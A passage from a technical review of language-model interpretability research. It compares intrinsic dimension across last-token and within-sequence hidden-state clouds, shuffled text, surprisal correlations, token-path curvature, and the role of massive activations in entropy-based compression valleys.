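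Viswanathan and colleagues offer a separate explanation for the within-sequence rise, based on the model's loss. Shuffled text is harder to predict, so its loss is higher, and texts with a higher loss tend to have a higher within-sequence dimension. The loss can't explain why the two clouds differ, because shuffling raises it whichever vectors a researcher collects.

### Less structure, fewer variables

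Cheng and colleagues infer from the low dimension of shuffled text that the peak depends on the network doing meaningful linguistic processing. A trained model can work out from "The cat sat on the mat" who sat, where they sat and that it happened in the past, but it can recover little more from "mat the on sat cat the" than which words occurred and which came last. Over thousands of shuffled texts, the final vectors would then vary with fewer things than those of intact texts.

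This account fits the findings that untrained models show no peak and that the shuffling effect emerges during training. It also fits the near-zero gap for five-word sentences, which have little structure for shuffling to destroy.

Cheng and colleagues' result has another possible explanation. They shuffled words across whole collections, so every shuffled text is a random sample from the same pool of words. This removes differences in topic, which could lower the last-token dimension even if the model did not use grammar.

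Loss of topic can't be the only cause, because the dimension also fell when Lee and colleagues shuffled words within sentences and when Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled them within excerpts. Those texts kept all their words and therefore most clues to their topic. But loss of topic could account for part of the fall in Cheng and colleagues' results. A researcher could find out how much by applying both kinds of shuffling to the same texts.

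Schulte and Rügamer argue that the standard estimators don't recover a cloud's true dimension and instead reflect how broadly its variance spreads across directions. Lee and colleagues' results don't fit that interpretation easily, because shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension but raised the linear one. Whether or not the interpretation is right, a lower estimate isn't a direct count of the variables the model has computed.

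### Can the same account explain the rise within a text?

Shuffling a document raises its within-sequence dimension, even though it should make nearly all of the document's 1,024 points depend on fewer variables, since every token ends some prefix. Taken alone, this dependence on fewer variables predicts that the within-sequence dimension will fall too.

The account can still work if we distinguish the features that the vectors depend on from those that change between vectors. In a coherent document, the subject, style and current event stay much the same from one token to the next, so they add little to the within-sequence dimension. After shuffling, each token comes just after a new random selection of words. The model may compute fewer features, but more of them can change independently from token to token.

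In the toy dimension count used earlier, the two dimensions moved in opposite directions only if shuffling removed more topic dimensions than it added residual ones. Suppose shuffling a whole collection removes all 20 topic dimensions and raises the number of residual dimensions from 8 to 14, while position still adds 1 dimension to the within-sequence cloud.

| Cloud | Ordinary text | Shuffled text |
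|---|---|---|
| Last-token | 20 + 8 = 28 | 0 + 14 = 14 |
| Within-sequence | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

Shuffling lowers the last-token dimension and raises the within-sequence one because it moves them towards each other. The value of 14 is invented, but any residual between 8 and 28 would have the same effect.

Shuffling should make the two clouds more alike. In ordinary text, tokens 300 and 700 of one document have much more in common than tokens from two unrelated documents. In a long string of random words they don't, because their recent contexts are separate random selections, just as they would be in two different strings. A row of the table of hidden states then looks much like a column, apart from the effects of position and of the early words that both tokens can still attend to.

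This leads to a prediction that doesn't follow from the shared-meaning explanation. On text from a shuffled collection, the two dimensions should nearly match if researchers measure both with the same number of points and neighbourhood size. They should match less closely if researchers shuffle each document separately, because a shuffled article about tax law still consists of words about tax law.

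No one seems to have tested this prediction, but measurements in the first version of Viswanathan and colleagues' paper are consistent with it. At layer 10 of Llama 3, the average angle between the directions from a token to its two nearest neighbours was closer to 60 degrees in shuffled text than in ordinary text.

We would expect an angle of 60 degrees if each vector were a common centre plus an independent random deviation in many dimensions. Any three such points are about equally far apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. The occurrences of one word could be arranged this way if each random context pushed the word's vector in an unrelated direction, which would also give the cloud a high dimension.

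They also measured the share of each token's two nearest neighbours that remained its nearest neighbours in the next layer. Around the peak, this share was lower in shuffled text. Two tokens in a coherent document may stay close because they play similar roles, and random contexts may make them less likely to stay close. However, both results could have other causes, and neither measurement compares the within-sequence cloud with a last-token cloud.

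### What else differed between the experiments

| | Last-token experiment | Within-sequence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Points per cloud | 10,000 | 1,024 |
| Length of context | 20 words or punctuation marks | 1 to 1,024 tokens |
| Source of the shuffled words | The whole collection | The same document |
| Units shuffled | Whole words and punctuation marks | Tokens, including fragments of words |
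| Range scaling | 16 to 512 | 2 in the first version, 4 in the revision |

Cheng and colleagues also chose the neighbourhood size separately for ordinary and shuffled text. For Llama 3 on BookCorpus, they used a range scaling of 64 for ordinary text and 256 for shuffled text. This could bias the comparison, but it can't explain the whole fall, because the shuffled peak was also lower for Pythia and OPT on BookCorpus, where they used the same setting for both versions.

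The last-token peak in ordinary text doesn't depend on large neighbourhoods either, since Baroni and colleagues found it with TwoNN.

Context length remains the largest untested difference. The shuffled last-token clouds described above come from texts of at most 20 words or tokens, while most points in a within-sequence cloud follow hundreds of tokens. Lee and colleagues found that the fall became larger as sentences grew from 5 to 17 words, so there is no sign that the fall would reverse in longer texts, although 17 words is still far short of 1,024 tokens.

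The unit of shuffling could also matter. The within-sequence experiment shuffled tokens, which can scatter the pieces of a word like "unbelievable" across the document. It therefore destroyed some information about individual words that the last-token experiment preserved by shuffling whole words.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A crossed experiment would vary one of these factors at a time. Researchers could take 1,024 documents of 1,024 tokens each and prepare three versions: the ordinary text, the text shuffled within each document, and text from a shuffled collection. Running the model on each version would give a square table of hidden states at every layer, with a row for each document and a column for each token position.

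Each row is a within-sequence cloud, and each column is a last-token cloud for prefixes of one length. All the clouds have 1,024 points, and researchers can measure them at the same range scalings. Comparing columns 20, 128 and 1,024 would show whether the effect of shuffling depends on context length.

The rows would still mix short and long contexts. Researchers could remove this difference by cutting one document into overlapping windows of 20 tokens, running the model on each window separately and keeping its last hidden state. A document of 1,024 tokens has 1,005 such windows. The points come from one document, as in a within-sequence cloud, but all have the same amount of context, as in a last-token cloud.

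The final tokens also need to match the tokens in the document. If the document contains 50 commas, the last-token cloud should include 50 commas, each the last token of a different document, and likewise for the other tokens. Otherwise a difference in vocabulary could look like an effect of context.

The possible causes predict different results:

| Main cause of the contrast | Expected result |
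|---|---|
| Context length | Shuffling lowers the dimension of column 20 but raises that of column 1,024 |
| Neighbourhood size | The direction of the change within one kind of cloud depends on the range scaling |
| Source of the shuffled words | The direction of the change depends on whether researchers shuffle documents or whole collections |
| Choice of cloud | Columns fall and rows rise at every length and scale |

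If the two dimensions are also nearly equal on text from a shuffled collection, that would support the idea that shuffling removes the difference between rows and columns.

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have run the full experiment. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) examines how the tokens within single prompts vary together in 14 models, but its main analysis measures the spread of variance rather than the dimension estimated from neighbours.

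*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) has the closest design, which crosses text length with word order. It uses Wikipedia texts of 15 tokens and of 500 to 600 tokens, each in an ordered and a shuffled version. Every text ends in a full stop that stays in place during shuffling, so the final token is always the same. A second analysis uses the fourth-from-last token, which varies between texts. This design controls for length and the final word, but it collects tokens at matching positions across many texts, so it doesn't include a within-sequence cloud.

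## Which cloud tracks how well the model predicts text?

Shuffling a text makes it harder to predict, and it raises the dimension of one cloud while lowering that of the other. This raises the question of whether dimension also correlates with predictability among ordinary texts. The usual measure of predictability is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one given 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. The average surprisal over a text is the model's loss on it. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal and ranks texts in the same order.

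### The published correlations

Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, compared 28 datasets, including film reviews, tweets and Java code. For each one, they built a last-token cloud from up to 50,000 texts and compared its highest dimension in any layer with the perplexity. In OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation was 0.51, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). They estimated dimension here with expected simplex skewness (ESS), which uses the shape formed by a point's ten nearest neighbours. With TwoNN, the correlation was only 0.13.

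In the later study that found the mid-layer peak, Cheng and colleagues compared 15 combinations of five models and three text collections. Higher peaks tended to go with lower surprisal. Viswanathan and colleagues compared individual texts, using the within-sequence clouds of their 2,244 documents. The table shows their results for OPT-6.7B next to the last-token results. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated.

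| Cloud | One data point | Data points | Estimator | Rank correlation with surprisal | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token | A dataset | 28 | ESS | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Last-token | A dataset | 28 | TwoNN | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Last-token | A model and a text collection | 15 | GRIDE, larger neighbourhoods | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| Within-sequence | A text | 2,244 | TwoNN | 0.69 | below 0.01 |
| Within-sequence | A text | 2,244 | GRIDE, range scaling 8 | 0.73 | below 0.01 |

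The within-sequence result is much more secure. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.67 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.17 to 0.74 for 0.51 and −0.79 to 0.07 for −0.46. Viswanathan and colleagues also found positive correlations in Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia from the early layers onwards. In Llama 3 the correlation also appeared with ESS, so the choice of estimator doesn't explain why single texts give a clearer result.

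The 0.51 correlation between perplexity and dimension comes partly from scrambled text. Six of the 28 datasets were made from two others by shuffling the tokens of each text, swapping every word in the vocabulary for another, or substituting random tokens. For Wikipedia text, all three changes raised both perplexity and dimension, which pushes the correlation up. Vocabulary size also correlated with dimension (0.50) but not with perplexity, so it doesn't explain the link between perplexity and dimension.

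The rise under shuffling does not fit the account in the previous section, under which the dimension of these last-token clouds should have fallen. The increase was small, but it appeared with nearly all the estimators, including TwoNN. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni used texts of varying length, up to the model's context limit, rather than 20-token excerpts. Many such texts presumably end in a full stop, and shuffling would replace it with an arbitrary word, adding variety at the position they measured. They also compared the highest dimension in any layer, which may come from different layers before and after shuffling. Most of their curves were fairly flat, without the clear peak that the later study found. Until someone repeats both designs on the same texts, the fall in last-token dimension is best treated as a finding about short excerpts.

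### Texts, datasets and models

Correlations computed over different kinds of data points can have opposite signs without contradicting each other. Suppose two models each read an easy text and a hard one, with these invented results.

| Model | Text | Surprisal | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Easy | 3 | 8 |
| Weaker | Hard | 4 | 12 |
| Stronger | Easy | 2 | 12 |
| Stronger | Hard | 3 | 16 |

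Within either model, the text with the higher surprisal has the higher dimension. Between models the relationship is negative, since the weaker model averages a surprisal of 3.5 and a dimension of 10, while the stronger one averages 2.5 and 14. Differences in surprisal reflect how hard the texts are when the model is fixed, and how good the models are when comparing their averages.

The 0.51 and the −0.46 can therefore both be right, although both describe last-token clouds. The 0.51 comes from comparing datasets within a single model, while the −0.46 comes mostly from comparing models. Pythia's training gives some support for a negative relationship between models, since its last-token dimension grew in every layer as it learned to predict text.

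For the same reason, the table doesn't show which cloud tracks prediction better. The within-sequence correlation is stronger, as Viswanathan and colleagues say, but the two clouds can't be compared text by text because a single text has no last-token dimension. A fair test would use the same data points for both clouds. Researchers could average the within-sequence dimension over each of the 15 combinations of model and text collection. They could also sort a large set of texts into bands by surprisal and build one last-token cloud from each band. None of these studies did either. For now, only the within-sequence cloud can be used to flag an individual text as hard to predict.

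The last-token cloud gives a stronger result for a different property, the layer where the peak begins. Over the same 15 combinations, an earlier start went with lower surprisal (correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that finishes its linguistic analysis sooner has more layers left to refine its prediction. This is plausible, but the 15 points come from only five models, and three of the points are from OPT, whose peak comes about ten layers later than the others'. Surprisal per token is also an imperfect way to compare models because they divide text into tokens differently.

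A dataset's dimension may also help predict how well a model will adapt to it. In OPT-6.7B, datasets with a higher last-token dimension before fine-tuning tended to have a higher perplexity afterwards, with a correlation of 0.73. Since perplexity before fine-tuning also correlates with dimension, this may partly be because datasets that are hard to predict before fine-tuning remain hard to predict afterwards.

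### From dimension to uncertainty

Viswanathan and colleagues offer a reason for the within-sequence correlation, which runs through the last layer in three steps:

1. The model multiplies each final hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A linear map like this can't add dimensions, and it loses none unless it flattens some direction. In Llama 3, the logarithms of the two dimensions had a correlation of 0.98 across texts.
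2. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. The logarithm of the logits' dimension had a correlation of 0.6 with the average entropy, or uncertainty, of a text's predictions.
3. Average entropy is close to average surprisal, so a text with a high dimension should also have a high loss.

The third step depends on calibration. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.7 and "rug" 0.3, the entropy is 0.61 nats. The surprisal is 0.36 nats if "mat" comes next and 1.20 if "rug" does, and these average 0.61 only if "mat" follows 70% of the time. Viswanathan and colleagues say that average entropy and average surprisal should agree over many tokens, but averaging over more tokens wouldn't make them agree if the model is confidently wrong. In their data, the two were approximately equal.

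The second step is the weakest link. A correlation of 0.6 means that dimension accounts for about 36% of the variation in entropy between texts. To show why the two might be related at all, Viswanathan and colleagues use an idealised case. Suppose the model chooses among D words, and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1. The expected entropy is

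H(D) − 1 = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D

where H(D) is the sum of the fractions from 1/1 to 1/D. With two words the expected entropy is 0.5 nats. With 10 it is 1.93 nats, about as uncertain as an even choice among 7 words, and with 40 it is 3.28 nats, or an even choice among about 27. For large D the formula grows like the logarithm of D.

D is the number of words, and the cloud of possible predictions has one dimension fewer. With two words, fixing one probability fixes the other, so the predictions lie along a line. With three words, they fill a triangle. The clouds for 10 and 40 words therefore have 9 and 39 dimensions. The correction hardly matters here, since clouds of 10 and 40 dimensions would give 2.02 and 3.30 nats.

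### When confident predictions fill many dimensions

In the Dirichlet example, how widely each prediction spreads its probability is tied to how many ways the predictions differ from one another, but the two can vary separately. Suppose a model has memorized a text, and at every position it gives 99% probability to the correct next token and divides the remaining 1% among 41 others. The entropy is at most 0.093 nats, because almost all the probability is on one token. Yet the division of the last 1% can change in 40 independent ways from position to position. Logits are logarithms of probabilities plus a constant, so a change from 0.01% to 0.02% moves them as much as a change from 10% to 20%. The cloud of logits can therefore have 40 dimensions or more even when every prediction has low entropy.

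The Dirichlet family includes such cases. Lowering all its parameters from 1 to 0.01 makes lopsided predictions much more common. With 40 words, the expected entropy falls from 3.28 nats to 0.50, but the cloud still has 39 dimensions. This entropy is well below the value for 10 words in the original example.

Comparing the two clouds gives another reason for doubt. The predictions for many texts of equal length can be arranged in rows and columns, like the hidden states earlier. Every prediction belongs to one row and one column, so the average entropy over rows must equal the average over columns. If dimension determined entropy, rows and columns should have similar dimensions, but the published values are around 10 for rows and 40 for columns. Those are typical values across layers, not measurements of the logits. If a large gap persists at the last layer, dimension can indicate entropy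 only when comparing clouds of the same kind.

The correlation of 0.6 is therefore a finding about the texts and the model, not a consequence of the softmax function. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may fail for clouds with other shapes.

Their own middle-layer results support the same point. They decoded predictions from each layer with the Tuned Lens, which applies a trained linear map and a constant shift to a hidden state, then uses the model's own final steps to produce probabilities. If the softmax function linked dimension and entropy, the two should rise together in these layers too. In three GPT-2 models they did, with correlations above 0.5 from the early layers onwards, and in the Pythia models this held from the middle layers. In Llama 3 and OPT the correlation wasn't positive until the late layers, and in Llama 3 it was about −0.5 around layer 20.

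Viswanathan and colleagues don't explain this negative correlation. At the same layers, a text's dimension in Llama 3 correlates positively with the loss on the model's final prediction. They point out that a text's dimension in earlier layers correlates with its dimension in the last layer, at above 0.6, which could explain why the positive correlation also appears in earlier layers. But it doesn't explain why texts with a high dimension have such confident intermediate predictions.

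### Curvature of the token path

Intrinsic dimension ignores the order of the points. A within-sequence cloud also has a path through it, from the first token's hidden state to the second's and so on, and the shape of this path may say more about the next prediction. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) introduced a measure of how sharply the path bends in language models, following work on how the visual system represents video. If x_k is the hidden state of token k at some layer, the step to the next token is

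v_k = x_(k+1) − x_k

and the curvature is the angle between one step and the next:

c_k = arccos[ v_k · v_(k+1) / (|v_k| |v_(k+1)|) ]

The angle is 0 degrees for a straight path and 180 for a complete reversal. Independent random points in many dimensions form nearly equilateral triangles, so a path through them turns by about 120 degrees at each step. Hosseini and Fedorenko found that curvature starts near this chance level in early layers and reaches its minimum in the middle ones, especially for predictable text. They suggest that a model can extrapolate more easily from a straight path.

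King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether curvature predicts uncertainty about the next token. They averaged the last three angles before each prediction, which involve five tokens, and compared this average with the prediction's entropy. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, both small and old by late-2026 standards, sharper bends went with higher entropy. The correlation was strongest around the layers where the path was straightest, where it was still only about 0.15, accounting for roughly 2% of the variation in entropy.

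This is much smaller than the 0.69 for within-sequence dimension, but the two aren't directly comparable because the data points again differ. King and colleagues predict the entropy at a single token from one number, whereas the 0.69 comes from averages over 1,024 tokens, which remove most of the token-by-token variation. In Pythia, curvature dropped and the correlation rose sharply about 0.7% of the way through training, close to step 1,000. Lee and colleagues saw the last-token dimension change its pattern across the layers at roughly the same point.

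King and colleagues tested for a causal effect by changing hidden states in a middle layer while keeping the text the same. They moved one token's vector by a fifth of the distance to the next token's, tried 300 directions, and recorded how curvature and entropy changed. They found no reliable relationship between the two for random directions or for the directions in which hidden states vary most overall. When they restricted the changes to directions the path had recently taken, higher curvature reliably went with higher entropy, and the effect was largest in the plane of the last two steps.

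This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't completely isolate curvature, because moving a vector within that plane also changes its position and the length of the last step, either of which could affect the prediction. The effect also depends on the layer. In Pythia's late layers, the same kind of change reversed the relationship and scrambled the model's ranking of possible next words, which King and colleagues interpret as general disruption.

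They then changed the geometry by training a 12-layer GPT-2 model on 100 million tokens with an extra penalty on curvature in layers 7 and 8. For comparison, they trained one version without the penalty and another that rewarded curvature, using three random starts for each. The straighter models had slightly lower entropy than the baseline on all three test datasets, and the more curved models had higher entropy on two. These comparisons used only sentences whose curvature had moved in the intended direction in both sets of models, so they may overstate the typical effect.

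The three versions had similar validation losses, so the straighter models had become more confident without getting better at predicting text. If the baseline was well calibrated, some of the extra confidence was unjustified. Training can evidently change entropy while leaving average surprisal about the same, although the two are used almost interchangeably in the argument from dimension to loss.

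*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also reports straightening in a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, across 600 passages, and finds less of it when the tokens are shuffled. Curvature can also show where a text changes, such as at the end of a sentence. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), curvature rose just before the end of a sentence, fell to a minimum at the last word and then recovered. A dimension estimate for the whole text would average over this pattern, and a last-token cloud can't show it because it has only one point per text.

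### The correlation dimension of a text

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, measured the dimension of a model's predictions directly. For every position in a text, they took the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to all possible next tokens. These vectors are the logits minus a constant for each position, so they form almost the same cloud as in the argument from dimension to entropy. The correlation dimension, d, describes how quickly the share of pairs closer than a distance ε grows with that distance:

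S(ε) ∝ ε^d

Doubling the distance multiplies the number of close pairs by about 90 if d is 6.5, and by 1,024 if d is 10. A close pair is two places in the text where the model predicts much the same continuation. Du and Tanaka-Ishii interpret such a pair as a possible skip, since leaving out the words in between would hardly change what comes next.

With well-trained models, this dimension averaged about 6.5 across the 60 longest articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It was near 5 for computer code, below 2 for explicitly repetitive text, and typically above 10 for randomly shuffled text. Shuffling therefore raises this dimension, as it does the dimension of the within-sequence cloud.

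However, the correlation dimension can rise or fall as a model's predictions improve. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii limited how many earlier tokens a model could use, the dimension rose from about 3 with a single token to about 8 with 32, then fell to around 6.5 with longer contexts. During training, the dimension in the larger Pythia models dropped early on, rose, and then slowly declined, while perplexity fell throughout. Viswanathan and colleagues saw a similar rise and decline in Pythia's within-sequence dimension, but their evidence for the late decline came from a single prompt.

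The relationship can reverse again between models, with a higher dimension in those that recall more facts. One of the encyclopedia articles contains a long list of obscure theologians. Falcon3-10B, which recalled several of the names, had a dimension of 8.49 on this article, while Qwen2.5-32B, which mostly invented them, had 4.42. All five models with a dimension below 5 invented names, and the two above 6 recalled some. This comparison covers only one article and seven models.

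Within a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, the dimension and perplexity of the 60 articles had a correlation of −0.01. This is the most direct challenge to the link with surprisal. The article on egalitarianism had the lowest perplexity, 3.14, and a dimension of 7.07. The article on the prisoner's dilemma had a similar perplexity, 3.58, but the lowest dimension, 3.28. With 60 articles, a true correlation of 0.6 would be very unlikely to produce a result this close to zero by chance.

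Texts written to be incoherent show the same pattern. Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o answer 20 general questions normally and then write disjointed passages on the same questions. The disjointed passages had a higher average perplexity (13.24 against 10.79) but a lower dimension (3.96 against 5.04). Shuffling words raises both quantities, so making a text hard to follow doesn't necessarily affect its dimension in the same way as destroying its grammar.

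*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) also found that dimension and cross-entropy (average surprisal) were largely uncorrelated once it controlled for text length. It measured dimension with encoders, so its clouds aren't directly comparable. Length can't explain the correlation Viswanathan and colleagues found, because they cut every document to 1,024 tokens.

Genre might explain some of it. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* found that dimension depends strongly on style and genre, and the encyclopedia articles are all of one kind. The Pile mixes 22 sources, including computer code, which tends to be both repetitive and easy to predict. A difference between code and prose could produce a strong correlation across the whole collection even if dimension were a poor guide to which of two essays is harder to predict. Differences between the estimators might also contribute.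 Calculating the correlation within each of the Pile's sources from Viswanathan and colleagues' data would show how much of the 0.69 remains when the texts are of the same kind.

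## Do measures of overall spread show the same divide?

Intrinsic dimension depends only on the distances between near neighbours. Other measures use the whole cloud to find how evenly its vectors spread over the available directions. By these measures, many models look most compressed in their early and middle layers, where intrinsic dimension peaks.

### Matrix-based entropy

Put the cloud's N vectors into the rows of a matrix Z and take the inner product of every pair of rows. The resulting N × N table, ZZᵀ, has N eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N. Each eigenvalue is the amount of the cloud's total squared length that lies along one direction, so dividing by their sum gives shares that add up to 1. Matrix-based entropy is the entropy of those shares:

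S(Z) = −Σ p_i log p_i, with p_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j

Four perpendicular vectors of equal length have shares of ¼ each and an entropy of log 4, or 1.39 nats. Four identical vectors have a single share of 1 and an entropy of 0. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of directions, which is 4 for the perpendicular vectors and 1 for the identical ones. Several papers report this number as the "effective rank" or "RankMe".

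A winding curve can have a high entropy even though its intrinsic dimension is 1. Entropy also weights each vector by its squared length, so a vector ten times as long as another has a hundred times the weight. Adding the same vector to every point can also change the entropy, as it can with Song and colleagues' correlator.

### Prompt entropy and dataset entropy

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to two clouds. Its "prompt entropy" describes a within-sequence cloud, and its "dataset entropy" describes a mean-pooled cloud. Comparing them doesn't test the divide found with intrinsic dimension, because dataset entropy isn't computed on a last-token cloud.

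On Wikipedia text, prompt entropy in Pythia-410M fell sharply in the middle layers and then rose, a pattern now called a compression valley. The valley deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters. BERT's entropy stayed high across its layers. Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention, had a much flatter curve.

Skean and colleagues also tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and ranking texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains between 2% and 16%. They suggest that the middle layers work well because they discard noise while keeping useful information.

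The valley can't be the only reason, because Mamba's intermediate layers also beat its last layer. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), reported that using the best layer instead of the last raised the average score from 46.9% to 50.9% in a small Mamba model and from 49.8% to 53.3% in Pythia-410M.

The best representations also don't occur where entropy is lowest. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces the entropy valley but finds that texts separate cleanly by meaning only after entropy starts to rise. In multiple-choice tests of Qwen2.5-7B, Eliasof found that effective rank was lowest about 11% of the way through the network, while answers decoded from intermediate layers were most accurate about 74% of the way through.

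### A theorem linking the two entropies

Skean and colleagues give a theorem connecting prompt entropy to dataset entropy. Stated informally, for N prompts and D-dimensional hidden states, dataset entropy is on the order of log(D²/N) if every prompt's entropy is near its maximum, and log(D²/N³) if every prompt's entropy is near its minimum. They conclude that varied token vectors within prompts help a model keep different prompts apart.

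The proofs in the appendix need strong conditions:

- Rotating the input must rotate the model's output in the same way.
- Every token's vector must have length 1.
- The inputs must come from a Gaussian distribution with no preferred direction.
- For the maximum-entropy result, each prompt must have exactly D tokens, which would be 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter models discussed earlier.

Ordinary text in a trained transformer doesn't meet these conditions. The proofs also use a different entropy from the one Skean and colleagues define. The proofs' version is based on squared shares, −log Σ p_i², but doesn't divide the eigenvalues by their sum, so the result depends on how long the averaged vectors are. Averaging 4,096 unit vectors gives a vector of length 1/64 if they are perpendicular to each other and length 1 if they are identical.

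With the division restored, length no longer matters. The averages point in random directions in both cases, so both dataset entropies are about log N when N is much smaller than D. For example, with 100 prompts and D = 4,096, log(D²/N) is 12.0 nats, but the matrix-based entropy of 100 points can't exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a layer with low prompt entropy to have low dataset entropy.

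### One very long vector

A later paper traces the valley to a single token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had found that a few coordinates of a few hidden states can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In Llama 2 7B, these values appear in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and stay largely the same whatever the text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such large values as common across modern model families.

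*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a token must lower the entropy. Suppose a prompt has 1,024 tokens with mutually perpendicular vectors. All the vectors have length 1 except the first, whose length varies in the table.

| Length of first vector | Its share of total squared length | Entropy in nats | Effective directions |
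|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.93 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 8.9% | 6.61 | 745 |
| 100 | 90.7% | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.015 | 1.02 |

The other 1,023 vectors are the same in every row. Lengthening one vector reduces the effective number of directions from 1,024 to about one.

Their theorem covers vectors that aren't perpendicular. Let M be the squared length of the first vector and R the total squared length of the others. Let a be the fraction of R that lies along the first vector's direction. The largest eigenvalue is then at least M + aR, so its share of the total is at least

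p = (M + aR) / (M + R)

The entropy is highest when the remaining share, 1 − p, is spread evenly over the other directions. If there are r directions in total and the first vector dominates, this gives an upper limit:

S ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

In the example, a is 0 and the limit equals the actual entropy. In Pythia-410M's middle layers, the limit nearly matched the measured values.

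Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran about 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. The length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, and the entropy fell at the same point. Changes in the two quantities from layer to layer had an average correlation of −0.9. Code and ordinary prose gave similar results, as did Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT OSS 120B, although these larger models were tested on only one prompt. Near the end of the network, the other tokens' vectors grew longer, the ratio of the first token's length to theirs fell below 10, and the entropy recovered.

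In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that in Qwen3 8B, the feed-forward network in layer 7 of 36 adds the huge values to the residual stream. They stay there until layers 35 and 36 add values of the opposite sign, which cancel them. This fits Skean and colleagues' observation that entropy drops sharply once a layer's output is added to the residual stream, but only mildly in the output itself.

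### Removing the long vector

The first token is often also an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention whatever its content. The attention weights in each head must add up to 1, even when no token contains information useful to that head. Weight placed on the first token adds little to the head's output because the token's value vector is close to zero.

To test whether the long vector causes both effects, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the feed-forward network's contribution to the first token in the layers that create the huge values. They changed nothing else in those layers. In Llama 3 8B, deleting it in the first layer was enough:

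| Llama 3 8B | Original | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the middle layers | 0.02 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Share of heads using the first token as a sink | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |
| Length of first vector relative to others | about 100 times or more | within a factor of 2 |

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give these entropies in bits, but elsewhere they plot normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. An entropy of 0.5 bits means only about 1.4 effective directions, so the altered model would still be highly compressed, whereas a normalised entropy of 0.5 would mean about 14 directions for a prompt of 200 tokens. The values seem more likely to be normalised.

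In Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M, several layers create the huge values. Deleting the contribution in one of these layers restored part of the entropy, and deleting it in all of them removed the valley.

The link with attention sinks is less firm. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that sinks sometimes persisted after the entropy recovered. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, changing how models normalise their vectors suppressed the huge values but left the sinks in place. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also reports sinks without huge values. A sufficiently long vector always lowers the entropy, but whether it comes with an attention sink depends on the model's design.

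### Are the other tokens compressed too?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley as a stage in which the model compresses information before refining its prediction. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) similarly describes token representations as having collapsed when normalised entropy falls almost to zero. But the example above shows that near-zero entropy doesn't imply collapse, since an entropy of 0.015 is compatible with 1,023 tokens that all point in different directions.

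Nearly all current language models normalise the vectors before the next layer, so that layer doesn't receive them at their original lengths either. If we rescale the vectors in the last row of the table, their entropy returns to 6.93 nats.

The huge values also carry little information about the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting them to zero severely damages a model's performance, but replacing them with their average over many inputs, which is the same for every prompt, does little harm.

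There still seems to be evidence of some compression beyond the first token. Eliasof measured effective rank in 14 models after subtracting each prompt's mean vector, and found that it was lowest at an intermediate layer in 99.97% of 19,880 cases. The figure was 91% when he also rescaled each vector to the same length.

However, subtracting the mean before rescaling weakens this test, because a long vector affects all the others before rescaling can remove its influence. In the example with a vector of length 1,000, the mean has length 0.98, nearly all of it in the first token's direction. Subtracting it gives every other token a component of about that size in the opposite direction. After rescaling, this one direction accounts for 49% of the total squared length, and the effective rank is about 70 instead of 1,024.

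The position of the minimum also suggests that the first token causes it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum is at 11% depth, the fourth of 28 layers, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces that model's huge values to the feed-forward networks in layers 4 and 5. A cleaner test would leave out the first token and any others with huge values, or rescale the vectors before subtracting the mean.

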